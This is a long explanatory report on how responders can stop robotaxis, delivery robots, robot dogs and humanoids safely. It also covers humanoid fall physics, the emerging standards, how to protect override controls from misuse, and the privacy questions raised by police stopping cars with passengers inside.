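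Athena reduces the problem by sending its stop signal over three kinds of radio link at once. Fabian and colleagues switched it a thousand times in each of five settings. They timed how quickly the motor power came back on, which they considered a cleaner measurement than how quickly it went off. At 12 metres, the delay averaged 8 milliseconds with a clear view and 33 milliseconds through a stone wall, with a maximum of 128 milliseconds through the wall. With only the slowest link working, the average rose to about 250 milliseconds.

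The parts for Athena's wireless stop cost about €83, but its range is only about 20 metres with obstacles in the way and just over 70 metres without. In a large factory, one transmitter may not reach everywhere. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) describes a portable button that switches from one radio cell to the next as a worker carries it around.

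Designing a machine to stop when it loses its control signal seems to work in practice, although the tests are small. Ding and colleagues broke the connection to a humanoid robot in four ways, three times each, for example by switching off the wireless access point. The robot stopped without falling in all 12 trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

A wireless stop is of little use to a firefighter who meets an unfamiliar robot, because the robot's operator has the transmitter. Stopping immediately on loss of signal is also a poor rule for a robotaxi. In a factory, an unnecessary stop interrupts production, but a taxi that stopped in every mobile dead spot could block an ambulance. Several robotaxi companies have their cars pull over instead.

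### Why a robotaxi has no outside red button

Carmakers have never needed an outside stop button, because the driver had a brake pedal. The machinery standards do not determine whether driverless taxis need one, since road vehicles have their own approval rules. Even California's SB 1246 will allow remote control by company staff instead of an override at the vehicle.

Companies fit stop controls inside driverless vehicles. Motional (2021) wrote that most developers, itself included, had some kind of "red button" in their vehicles. In an undated guide, May Mobility tells responders to stop a moving shuttle by pulling up the handbrake between the front seats. The onboard attendant described in the guide could do this easily, but a police officer would have to climb into the moving shuttle first.

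In 2020 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium urged companies to give passengers in driverless fleet vehicles an emergency stop, a call function or both. Its director, Edward Straub, compared these with the buttons in a lift, according to ANSI (2020), the American standards institute. A passenger who feels ill can usually wait a few seconds while the car finds a place outside the traffic lane, but someone standing in front of the wheels needs the car to stop immediately.

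#### The case for a button

A button's most obvious advantage is speed, since nobody would have to wait on hold, as dispatchers did during the San Francisco blackout. It would also work without a phone signal.

A button would also keep officers out of the car. Nicole Jones, an assistant chief of the San Francisco police, told federal regulators that officers were frustrated at having to put their heads inside robotaxis to talk to Waymo's staff, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Firefighters can press a large button with gloves on. Chemello (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*, warned that the Cybercab's touchscreen might not respond to a firefighter's gloved, sweaty or dirty hands, or might stop working if the car is damaged.

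People already know what a red button does. If every company put the same red button in the same place, an officer would not have to remember which of 18 plans applied. A button that locks in when pressed would also show the whole crew that somebody had stopped the car, which a remote employee's spoken promise to hold it would not do.

#### The case against

Anyone could press the button, including pranksters and people who want to trap a passenger. Others would mean well but press it when nothing was wrong. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who dozed off and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to check on him. People who now call emergency services about a sleeping passenger might press the button as well.

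A person has to be beside the car to press the button, which limits the risk raised by a second objection, that the car could stop in live traffic. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a taxi moving at 10 km/h would stop in about 1.5 metres. At 50 km/h it would need much more room, but nobody could reach the button at that speed. It is more likely that someone would press the button at a red light, leaving the car blocking the junction when the light turned green.

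A button that cut too much power could also trap passengers. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must not interfere with releasing trapped people. The button should therefore not simply cut the 12-volt supply, which electric latches and the parking brake may need. It should brake the car, apply the parking brake and block the drive, while leaving the doors and the voice link working.

The reset is harder to design than the stop. Anyone standing at a factory machine can release its stop button, but the same design on a driverless taxi would let a passer-by release a car that a paramedic had stopped. If only the company could release the car, an overloaded hotline could leave it stuck in the road.

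#### Where a button would help

An outside stop button would not have helped much on Nueces Street in Austin, where the Waymo had already stopped and the ambulance needed it to move. Most of the obstructions that crews complain about are like this. A button could have helped the San Francisco officer who had to use a flare to keep a Waymo off a fire hose, and it would help a crew that needed a halted car to stay still.

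A more limited control could serve much of the same purpose. It would act only when the vehicle was stationary or moving at walking pace, and would then hold it still. The cab switch on Kodiak's trucks already does something similar. A false press of such a control could still cause an obstruction but could not make a fast-moving vehicle brake suddenly.

There appears to be no published trial of an outside stop button on a robotaxi, and documented ones on driverless shuttles are hard to find. A slow shuttle would be a sensible first vehicle to test. Navya's Autonom, for example, carries up to 15 people at up to 25 km/h, mainly on private sites, where an unnecessary stop is much less likely to hold up an ambulance. Some passengers might be standing, so the button would have to stop the shuttle gently enough not to throw them to the floor.

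## Stopping delivery robots, robot dogs and humanoids

Most delivery robots travel along the pavement at about walking pace, so an officer can usually step in front of one. It is harder to make the robot leave, lift it, or find somebody who can switch it off. Switching off a robot that balances on legs can also make it fall on the person who did it.

### Delivery robots at emergency scenes

A fire crew in Jersey City, New Jersey, was lowering a 35-foot ladder near electrical service lines when a delivery robot made by Avride rolled into the scene. The officers in charge were looking up to check that the ladder's tip cleared the wires, so a firefighter had to point the robot out to them. They then stopped all work. The robot kept turning back and forth without finding a way through, until the crew carried the ladder back to its truck and moved a hose off the pavement to let it out. Battalion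 Chief Richard Gorman describes the incident first-hand in 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*, which is undated but no older than December 2025.

The crew had put up caution tape at chest height, well above the robot's sensors. Avride's local manager told Gorman that the robot would have recognised a traffic cone and stayed out. If so, a few cones under the tape would solve much of the problem at little cost, though there appears to be no published test of this.

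A police cordon in Chandler, Arizona, also failed to stop Dot, a delivery robot made by DoorDash. Dot approached a SWAT operation on its way to a customer and kept going after officers directed it to turn around. According to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, a DoorDash technician eventually took it away in a box truck. Officers also set off a flash-bang device that day, at a house rather than at the robot.

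Stepping in front of DoorDash's Dot is riskier than stepping in front of most pavement robots. It weighs 350 pounds (about 160 kg) and can reach 20 mph (Klebanov, 2025). At that speed it carries about 50 times the energy of a 100 kg robot moving at walking pace. *Meet Dot* describes testing over hundreds of thousands of miles of public road, including around emergency vehicles. That experience is useful, but a robot that steers safely round a parked police car may still not respond to an officer standing next to it.

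In 2022, police in Los Angeles were investigating a reported shooting at Hollywood High School, which turned out to be a hoax, 404 Media reported. A Serve Robotics delivery robot kept trying to get round the police tape until a cameraman lifted the tape, according to Gizmodo, and the robot then rolled past a group of officers. TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn't have* (2022) attributed the mistake to humans. Serve said in a statement quoted in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Serve Robotics all apologies as delivery robot rolls through crime scene* that it assigns supervisors to its robots for situations such as blockages. A remote supervisor can therefore send a robot into a scene as well as keep it out.

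Four years later, also in Hollywood, two robots that appeared to be Serve's met head-on and stopped beside about half a dozen responders who were helping a man in distress, Futurism reported. Stopping was the cautious response, but it left two obstacles next to the man.

Several robots can also fail together. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago on 31 August 2026. Coco apologised and said a deployment error had made them all reroute at once as they left their station. There was no emergency, but if an ambulance crew had needed that pavement for a stretcher, they would have had to move the robots one at a time.

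### A second look from the cloud

Avride has since described a system meant to recognize scenes like the one in Jersey City. In *Context is king*, Nefedov (2026) explains that the robot's own software can detect a police officer but has trouble distinguishing an officer walking home from one guarding a crime scene. So every few seconds the robot sends a snapshot to a larger AI model in the cloud, which describes the whole scene and compares it with a list of sensitive situations. The model never steers the robot, but if it finds a match, it alerts a remote assistant, who can look through the cameras and step in.

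This is a sensible use of a slow model, but it has a built-in delay. At 5 mph a robot covers 11 metres in five seconds, which may take it from the edge of a fire scene to the foot of the ladder before the assistant has detected anything. The system also needs a network connection. Nefedov, who runs Avride's delivery business, calls it "exceptionally accurate" at spotting unusual scenes but gives no figures for missed scenes or false alarms.

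Help from remote staff can also be slow. Gorman found that they took time to investigate how a robot had got into trouble before they got it out. A fire crew would rather they got the robot out first and investigated afterwards.

### Stopping, lifting and reporting a delivery robot

What an officer can do depends on the robot's weight and on whether its company has published instructions.

| Robot | Size | Speed | Public guide for responders |
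|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 220 pounds (100 kg) | Walking pace | Yes |
| Avride | About that of hand luggage | Under 5 to 7 mph in New Jersey | Apparently none for its pavement robots |
| DoorDash Dot | 350 pounds (160 kg) | Up to 20 mph | Apparently none |

Two strong people could drag a Serve robot aside, but one paramedic probably could not. Briefly's *My neighborhood is pushing back against sidewalk delivery robots* gives the weight of Serve's robot, and Avride gives the size of its own.

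Serve has done the most to prepare responders. Anyone can download its first responder interaction plan from Serve Robotics' *Safety & Privacy*. Diaz writes in *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)* that the company's operations centres can pause, reroute or disable a robot at any hour. Streeter (2026) writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that if a robot detects an impact, a remote supervisor reviews it first and may pass it to an incident team, which decides whether to send someone to collect the robot. Neither Diaz nor Streeter gives a response time.

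Streeter puts the robot's braking at about half the acceleration of gravity, or 4.9 metres per second squared. Once the brakes are on, the robot needs about 23 centimetres to stop from a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second. Dot would need about 8 metres to stop from 20 mph if it braked equally hard.

Avride's case is odd because the company has written a responder plan for its cars, with a hotline number and a code to scan. Those cars have carried a human operator who could help an officer, but the pavement robots travel alone. Driverless delivery vehicles that use the road can have much more detailed guides. The contents page of Robomart's *Emergency Response Guide & Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) lists sections on battery fires, an emergency stop, powering off and disabling the electrical system.

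Police have mostly advised the public to leave the robots alone. When Dot arrived in Paradise Valley, Arizona, in June 2026, the Paradise Valley Police Department issued a notice asking residents to give it space and not to tamper with it or obstruct it. The notice did not explain how to stop a Dot that was causing harm. Officers themselves generally have broad authority to control or disable equipment that interferes with an investigation, and FindLaw sees no exemption for commercial robots.

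Gorman's own checklist for firefighters also lacks a method for immobilising a robot. Its steps include telling the incident commander, using a barrier or a stop gesture, immobilising the robot "safely if needed", checking the battery and moving the robot out of the way. A crew without instructions could box the robot in with cones or equipment bags, or lift its driven wheels off the ground. Someone should then call the number on the robot, if there is one, and note its identification for the report.

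A wheeled robot may be harder to push when its battery is dead. The *LD-250 user's guide* on ManualsLib, for an indoor industrial transport robot, explains that releasing the wheel brakes takes battery power. It also advises pushing low down, near the centre of gravity, so that the robot does not tip over.

Releasing the emergency stop can also be dangerous. Robot House's *Releasing the emergency stop*, a page of instructions for a service robot at the University of Hertfordshire, warns that the robot may still have its old destination set and may immediately try to reach it. If a delivery robot worked the same way, releasing it inside a cordon could send it back towards the hoses. It is safest to carry the robot outside the cordon before releasing the stop, or to have the company cancel the delivery.

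### Battery fires

A robot left near a burning building can catch fire. Gorman lists radiant heat and water as possible causes of battery damage, and warns of toxic smoke and thermal runaway, in which one overheating lithium cell causes the next to overheat.

Makers' advice on putting out battery fires varies. Nuro's guide to the R1, an early delivery vehicle with 48-volt lithium packs in its floor, advised crews against using small quantities of water, Phoenix New Times reported, probably because a little water does not cool the cells enough to stop the reaction spreading. ManualsLib's *LD-250 Platform User's Guide* recommends a foam, dry chemical or carbon dioxide extinguisher for that robot's battery. Nuro's advice suits a fire crew with a hose, while the LD-250 advice suits a warehouse worker with an extinguisher. Neither guide covers what a police officer with a small extinguisher should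 do about an unfamiliar robot that has begun to smoke. Nobody should pick the robot up, and the officer should probably keep everyone back and leave it to the fire crew.

### Robot dogs

A robot dog's four legs make it much steadier than a humanoid, but they still need power to hold it up. When the power goes off, the robot sinks or drops to the ground. The drop is short on a level floor, but on a staircase the robot may slide or tumble, so nobody should stand below it when someone presses stop.

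Spot, a robot dog made by the American company Boston Dynamics, has a button at the rear of its body that locks out the motors, and its operator can also stop it from a handheld tablet. Spot's software can either cut motor power at once or lower the robot to the ground first, which is gentler but works only if the robot can still control its legs. To stop the Go2, a smaller and cheaper robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, the operator presses a combination of buttons on the remote. The motors then resist movement without holding the legs in place, and the robot sinks.

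A stranger who wants to stop a robot dog should therefore look for the person with the remote, who is usually nearby when the robot is in public. An operating procedure for the Go2, in a library under the name of Skild Robotics, tells operators to take manual control early, for example when a crowd is forming, rather than wait for a fault. That is good practice at an emergency scene too, but it doesn't help if the operator has been hurt or has run away. The officer then has to reach past moving legs to use a control on the robot itself.

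### Why a humanoid falls when the power goes off

A standing object stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above its support area, the ground enclosed by its points of contact. A four-wheeled delivery robot has a wide support area that hardly changes, so it stays upright when it loses power. A humanoid's support area is little larger than its feet, and while it is walking, its centre of mass is often outside that area, so it needs to take the next step to avoid falling.

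If a humanoid loses power and its joints go limp, its knees fold and it slumps. A body dropping freely through 0.8 metres takes 0.4 seconds, and friction in the joints would make the slump somewhat slower. If brakes lock the joints instead, the robot stays up as long as both feet are flat and nobody touches it, but it topples if it was in the middle of a step. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering body IEEE, advises assuming that a locked pose is unstable.

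The humanoids in their survey average 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. A rigid rod of the same height and weight gives a rough idea of how hard one falls. As the rod topples, its centre drops by half its length *L*, and the energy released goes into rotation. Setting the two equal gives the speed of the top end when it hits the ground:

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 metres per second

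This is about 25 km/h. The fall releases roughly 530 joules, nearly five times the energy of Serve's 100 kg robot moving at walking pace. A rod tipped two degrees past its balance point takes about 1.5 seconds to reach the ground. Streeter estimates that people need up to two seconds to react when distracted, so a paramedic bent over a patient might not move away in time.

A real robot bends and may put out its arms, so these figures are only a guide. Measurements would be better, but when Prather and Keller wrote in September 2025, nobody had published a standard test designed for humanoids. One test they propose is to knock a robot over and record the force of the impact and the robot's final pose. They also found that the contact limits for industrial robot arms cannot simply be applied to humanoids, because the effects of a humanoid striking somebody are still unknown.

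### Cutting power, crouching or holding still

Instead of dropping, the robot can lower itself to the ground. The software first has to stop the walk, perhaps with another step or two, so that the centre of mass is above the feet. It then bends the hips and knees, keeping the robot balanced, until the body rests on the ground and the motors can safely switch off. This requires battery power, working motors and sensors, and software that is still in control. For factory machines, this kind of controlled stop is called a category 1 stop, and cutting the power immediately is a category 0 stop.

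A third option is for the robot to freeze in place with its motors on. The times for the second and third options in this table are estimates.

| Stop | Time | Danger to someone nearby or underneath | Dependence on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | Body on the ground in about 0.4 to 1.5 seconds | The robot falls in a direction nobody controls | None |
| Crouch, then cut power | A few seconds | Low for someone standing clear; the robot may come down on someone underneath | High until it is on the ground |
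| Hold posture | About a second to stop moving | Leaves time to pull someone out, but the robot may fall later or move again | High for as long as it stands |

Humanoids seem able to hold still without falling, since the one in Ding and colleagues' trials stayed on its feet each time it lost its wireless link. But holding still is a category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered, so a humanoid whose emergency stop button only made it freeze would not meet the machinery standards.

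For a person standing clear, the best of the three options is for the robot to crouch and then cut the power. This fails if the walking software has malfunctioned, which may be why somebody pressed the button. As a backup, a simple timer separate from that software could cut the power after a few seconds, whether or not the robot has crouched. People nearby would then know that the motors would soon be off, although the robot might still fall.

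The safest way to stop a robot is different if somebody is underneath it. A robot leaning over a casualty would lower 66 kilograms onto them if it crouched, and drop the same weight if it lost power. It would be better for the robot to hold still while the crew pulled the person out, with someone ready to cut the power afterwards. A single stop button works the same way in every case, and a firefighter who has never seen the robot will not know which kind of stop it performs. Prather and Keller suggest classifying robots partly by what they do when somebody presses the emergency stop. If makers printed that on the robot's back, a firefighter could read it before pressing anything.

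Until then, distance is the best protection. Prather and Keller describe, as an example rather than a recommendation, a safety zone around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended in the direction it is moving. When a person enters the zone, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and positions itself so that it would fall away from them. Even if the robot can't do this, a crew can apply the same rule by staying about two metres back, and further if it is walking towards them or carrying something.

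Some humanoids have a wheeled base instead of legs. A robot with a broad four-wheeled base will probably stay upright when it loses power, but one that balances on two wheels will fall. A plastic cover may make it hard to see which type of base a robot has.

### The coming standard and its limits

No international safety standard yet covers robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. According to the proposal for one, circulated by the British trade association MTA, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude such robots, and the rules for industrial robots do not deal with the risks of moving around.

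The new standard is ISO 25785-1, which ISO listed as of June 2026 as a committee draft, an early stage at which national committees comment on the text. It will cover robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group. Publication is therefore likely around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version begun in January 2026.

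The standard will cover only industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not apply to a humanoid in the street. ISO refers makers of other robots to standards such as ISO 13482, for personal care robots. Prather and Keller found that ISO 13482 calls for designs that minimise the risk of falling but does not deal with robots that balance themselves. The one document they found that considers legged robots on pavements, ISO 4448-1, introduces a minimum distance for robots to keep from untrained bystanders, but it is a non-binding technical report meant to help governments write rules.

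It will be harder to prove that a humanoid's crouch is reliable than that a stop button is. Engineers rate a stop circuit by its dangerous failures per hour, but a humanoid can fall over with every part working if the floor is wet or somebody bumps into it. Prather and Keller argue that balance is better measured as a success rate across many situations. They recommend adopting the car industry's study of "functional insufficiencies", the term NHTSA used in its letter about robotaxis at emergency scenes. They also point out that a robot trying not to fall during a stop may swing an arm or step sideways, which creates a new danger.

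## Protecting stop and override controls from misuse

A control that any firefighter can use in two seconds will also work for a thief, a prankster or an attacker. Checking identity first will keep most of them out, but it will sometimes lock out a firefighter whose phone has no signal or whose badge is back at the station.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who ask a company to hold a car still is an impostor, and that the company's identity check catches every impostor but wrongly turns away 2% of genuine responders. For every 1,000 requests, the check stops one impostor and about 20 responders. That is worthwhile if the impostor could have stopped every taxi in the city, but not if they could only have blocked a lane for a few minutes.

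The right amount of checking therefore depends on what the control can do. The delays in this table are rough judgements.

| Power | Likely abuse | Delay a responder can accept | Suitable lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one machine and hold it | A blocked lane; a passenger stuck beside an attacker | A second or two | None, but a record of each use |
| Drive one away | Theft; a car used as a weapon | About a minute | Staff check the person at the car |
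| Command a fleet | Hundreds of vehicles stopped or misdirected | A minute or two | Credentials issued in advance |

California's law covers all three powers but leaves companies to decide how to secure them against misuse. Section 38751, as reproduced by FindLaw, has an open-ended definition of an emergency official and sets out no way to check that a caller is one.

### Stopping one machine

The best argument for leaving stop controls unlocked is that strangers can already stop autonomous vehicles. In 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel used traffic cones to disable robotaxis in San Francisco, in a campaign against the expansion of Waymo and Cruise (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (Urban@UW, 2023) reports dozens of incidents. The cone was meant to keep each car stopped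 until somebody removed it.

Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymos about 30 times since September 2026. He reportedly blocked the cars with a Toyota and cones. A lock on an official stop control would not have hindered him or the protesters, but it would slow down responders.

Misuse of a stop control is more serious when somebody is in the car. One night in May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that for about ten minutes, as they shattered the windscreen, Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. An outside stop button that locked in place could make such an attack easier. Staff could be allowed to release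 the button after checking the cameras, but they might do so without seeing a paramedic under the car, so the paramedic would still need chocks.

A false stop can also be dangerous on a machine that has to balance. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of security research on robot dogs, Sabouri (2026) warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make one miss its footing on stairs and fall. Someone sending a false stop by radio from across the street might make the robot fall on a bystander. An unlocked stop should therefore work only by touch, which limits a prankster to one machine at a time and makes them easier to identify.

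### Driving one away

In March 2024, a man got into the driver's seat of a Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger in Los Angeles. He tried to put it into Drive but could not work the controls, according to LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024). A Waymo employee warned him over the car's speakers to get out, then called the police, who arrested him. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the car did not move because the company had identified an unauthorised person inside.

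AZFamily's *How Waymo prevented a man in LA from stealing driverless vehicle* (2025) reported that a technician noticed another attempt in the city in January 2025, immobilised the car and called the police. The two failed thefts suggest that the lock on manual mode works, though two cases are not much evidence.

That lock is probably worth the time it adds. A stolen car can kill people, while a car stopped by a prankster mostly causes delay. The officer who drove a Waymo away in Austin took about a minute and a half, and checking identity took only part of that time. The lock is a bigger problem when the hotline is overloaded or the car has lost its connection, because then no responder can drive the car at all.

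### Commanding a fleet

During the San Francisco blackout, 829 Waymos were operating in the affected area. One false command to the fleet could stop them all in seconds, while a prankster stopping them by hand, at two minutes per car, would have needed more than 27 hours.

RAND's *The Police Could Be Controlling Your Self-Driving Car* (2016) argued that any police override would need standards for authentication and encryption, and a way to direct a command to one vehicle instead of every vehicle nearby. Companies already send fleet-wide commands to their own vehicles. 404 Media (2025) reported that in June 2025, after people set several Waymo cars on fire during protests in Los Angeles, Waymo stopped its cars from driving into the downtown area.

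An emergency geofencing message is less dangerous than a command to stop, because it can only direct cars to leave or avoid an area. A false one could still empty a district of taxis or push them into streets that crews need. California gives companies 30 business days to set up an official as a sender. They could issue credentials during that period, when doing so wouldn't delay an emergency response.

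#### Weak security in commercial robots

Security researchers have found several ways to take over robots made by Unitree, some of which could affect many machines at once.

- In April 2025, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported an apparent backdoor in the company's Go1 robot dogs that let anyone spy on customers.
- In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in two robot dogs and two humanoids that could spread from one robot to the next, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.
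- Qu, Xu and Xiao, in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a conference talk, described taking over any internet-connected G1 humanoid through a flaw in a cloud service.
- In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more flaws in the G1, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). An intruder could use them to switch off its collision detection and other safety checks.

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, noted that Laflamme had tested the spread between robots on only two machines in one room. Unitree fixed the cloud service part of the problem by early August, but at the end of that month The Hacker News could not confirm that any release of the robot's own software fixed either flaw (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

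Researchers demonstrated these flaws, but criminals could use them to injure people. Sabouri calculates that a 50 kg robot dog moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules of kinetic energy, about twice as much as a 100 kg delivery robot at walking pace. An intruder with full control of a robot's software can also disable any stop that depends on that software, but a button wired directly to the motors' power supply would still work.

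Giving each robot its own digital key can limit the damage if an attacker obtains one, because the other robots should stay safe. Sabouri reports that Boston Dynamics' Spot robots have separate keys, whereas Unitree's robots have had weaknesses in credentials shared across the fleet. Sabouri relied on public documents, so Spot may have undisclosed weaknesses.

### Ways to check who is asking

#### Caller verification

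A company can ask callers for their name and agency, as Waymo does, but an impostor can invent both. Ringing back through the agency's dispatch centre, on a number the company already has, is safer, but it might add a minute and gives dispatchers more calls to handle on their busiest days. If the call comes through the car itself, staff at least know that the caller is standing beside it, and may be able to see a uniform through the cameras.

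#### Physical keys

Many buildings keep their keys in a small locked box near the entrance, and the local fire service carries one key that opens every such box in its area. Lifts often have a firefighters' key switch too. A similar key switch on a driverless taxi could release the controls without a phone call or signal, so it would be a good backup when the hotline is overloaded.

People have a strong incentive to copy a key that opens every taxi, and once copies are in circulation, the company has to change the lock on every car. An electronic key is easier to cancel, but it needs power, and the cars need an up-to-date list of cancelled keys. Crews sent from a neighbouring county would also need the right key.

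#### Signed digital messages

A company or vehicle can check a signed order by computer. The official's device holds a secret digital key and uses it to calculate a signature from the exact text of the order. The recipient checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a single character, the check fails. An expiry time and a serial number inside the message let the recipient reject a genuine order that an attacker has recorded and sent again later.

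A vehicle can store the public keys in advance, so it could check an order from a nearby fire engine without a mobile network. The difficulty is deciding who gets a key across thousands of police and fire agencies, and cancelling keys quickly when somebody loses a device. A stolen police tablet would produce valid signatures until its key was cancelled.

The National Institute of Justice's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) summarises an expert panel that called for research on a standard way for officers to communicate securely with driverless vehicles. The panel also noted that electronic signalling could create a cybersecurity risk. In December 2025, the Police Executive Research Forum was still citing the need for secure communication.

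#### Rate limits

A company can cap the number of vehicles, or the size of the area, that one official can command in an hour. This limits the damage from a stolen credential, but the orders needed in the largest genuine emergencies can exceed the cap. Those orders should go to a second official for quick approval instead of failing.

#### Logs and a local control

A stop control on a vehicle could work like a break-glass fire alarm, which anyone can use but which leaves obvious evidence of its use. The control would lock in place, store the time and a few seconds of video, and send the record to the company once the connection returned. This would make pranksters easier to catch without delaying responders.

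Evidence deters people only if misuse has consequences. In Denver, police have photographs and video of the man throwing eggs and have identified the car he was driving. Prosecutors doubted that he had committed a crime because he caused no damage, though officials were still investigating in December 2026. Waymo says it has had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. In San Francisco, by contrast, prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism in 2025 after four documented attacks on Waymos. Legislators could remove similar doubt about false stops by treating them like false fire alarms.

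### When police stop a car with a passenger inside

On 6 July 2026, about half a dozen police officers in San Mateo, California, ordered two 15-year-olds out of a Waymo in a shopping-centre car park. Police said the pair had been drinking and shooting water beads from toy guns. Waymo had called the police and remotely directed the car into the car park (Ding, 2026, *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*). Police said a Waymo employee had told the riders that the car was having issues and was disabled (KTVU, 2026, *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns*).

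A police spokesperson called the stop "wholly appropriate" because the caller had reported somebody firing a gun from a moving vehicle, according to an email to NPR quoted in Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). On 4 September, Waymo pulled over another of its cars after detecting a firearm, and San Francisco police found a homemade rifle-style gun inside. Landymore (2026) reported in *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* that police arrested both young passengers. In both cases, officers could approach a stationary car without a chase, which was safer for everyone on the road.

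It is dangerous for armed officers to act on what a company employee believes a camera shows. In San Mateo the guns were toys, and a frightened teenager holding one could have died. If riders learn that companies hold suspects by telling them the car has broken down, they may also ignore a genuine instruction to stay inside or get out.

San Mateo police stressed that the riders were not locked in. The Marshall Project (2016) had earlier raised the possibility of child-locking a suspect's car from the inside and having it drive to the police station. Locked doors could kill passengers if the battery caught fire. They would also detain people before any officer had seen them, and staff might have picked the wrong car.

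In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures by the government, so police need a legal reason to stop a car. It generally does not restrict a private company acting on its own initiative. A stop that Waymo initiates may therefore be exempt from this requirement, but one that an officer requests probably would not be. Before driverless cars were common, Joh's *Automated Seizures* examined the legal and policy questions of remote, automated stops. *The Fourth Amendment in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that driverless cars will change traffic stops for better and worse, and will almost certainly confuse police, lawyers and courts.

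An earlier RAND report for the US National Institute of Justice suggested designing vehicles so that police could stop or move them remotely and identify their occupants, according to IBTimes UK. The report acknowledged risks to civil rights, privacy and security. Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* objected that such concerns tend to get little attention when surveillance powers expand.

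Officers at a scene mostly need something narrower. The COPS Office (2025), part of the US Department of Justice, summarised a white paper that drew on a survey of 378 responders. It stressed that responders must be able to recognise a driverless vehicle, signal it to stop and be sure it will stay stopped. A control at the car could meet the last two needs without identifying anyone inside, locking a door or giving police any footage.

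### Camera footage

Waymo tells police that it may provide data in response to proper legal process, such as a search warrant. One of its chief executives said in 2025 that the company would challenge, limit or reject requests made without such process, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. But this policy covers requests from police, and in San Mateo and San Francisco, Waymo contacted police first and told them what it had detected inside the car.

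Los Angeles police published a clip from a Waymo taxi in 2025, 404 Media reported. In the first half of that year, Google, Waymo's sister company, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information and disclosed some information in response to more than 80% of them. Those figures cover all of Google's platforms, including Waymo, so they do not show how often police obtain footage from a taxi. A 2022 analysis cited by Criminal Legal News found that few American states had specific laws on police access to driverless vehicles' data.

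Experts interviewed by NPR disagreed about how much monitoring of passengers is justified. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, compared the cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, disputed that companies have to monitor passengers at all, and warned against using a duty to report crime as a pretext for collecting everything. Schneier's comparison fits a quick check for damage such as a slashed seat, but it doesn't extend to recording, which a mirror can't do.

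Suspicion of the cameras can also lead to vandalism. During the 2025 protests in Los Angeles, demonstrators damaged Waymo cars, apparently because they feared that police could use the cars' video. There is no evidence that police used it.

Passengers may have less access to the footage than police do. After the attack in May 2026, Watson asked Waymo for the recording, and the company refused. Barmann reported that San Francisco police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo itself wanted to press charges.

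## What an emergency stop should guarantee and how to test it

An officer who presses a stop control on an unfamiliar robot is relying on its maker for several things at once. The control has to work, and the machine must not then fall on anybody or set off again. For a machine run by AI, seven guarantees would cover most of what a stranger needs:

1. A stranger can find the control and work it with a single action.
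2. The control works without a network or company staff.
3. The stop signal does not pass through the learned model that drives the machine.
4. The machine reaches a suitable safe state within a stated time and distance.
5. The machine stays in that state until a person releases it.
6. The machine shows people nearby that it will stay put.
7. A crew can then move it out of the way.

This list is a proposal that no existing standard sets out in full. ISO 13850 requires a factory machine's emergency stop to work with a single action and to stay in effect until someone resets it by hand. The rest of the list draws on how engineers build stop circuits and on what went wrong in San Francisco, Austin and elsewhere. Applying any of it, including the ISO requirements, to driverless taxis and pavement robots is also a proposal.

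### Making the guarantees precise

Waymo wrote its Jaguar guide for trained responders who already know how to deal with damaged vehicles. That is reasonable for a firefighter cutting a cable, but the first person who needs to stop a machine may be a police officer in their first week. The emergency stop should be visible from several metres away and large enough to press with gloves on. A road vehicle needs one on each side, because one side is often next to moving traffic.

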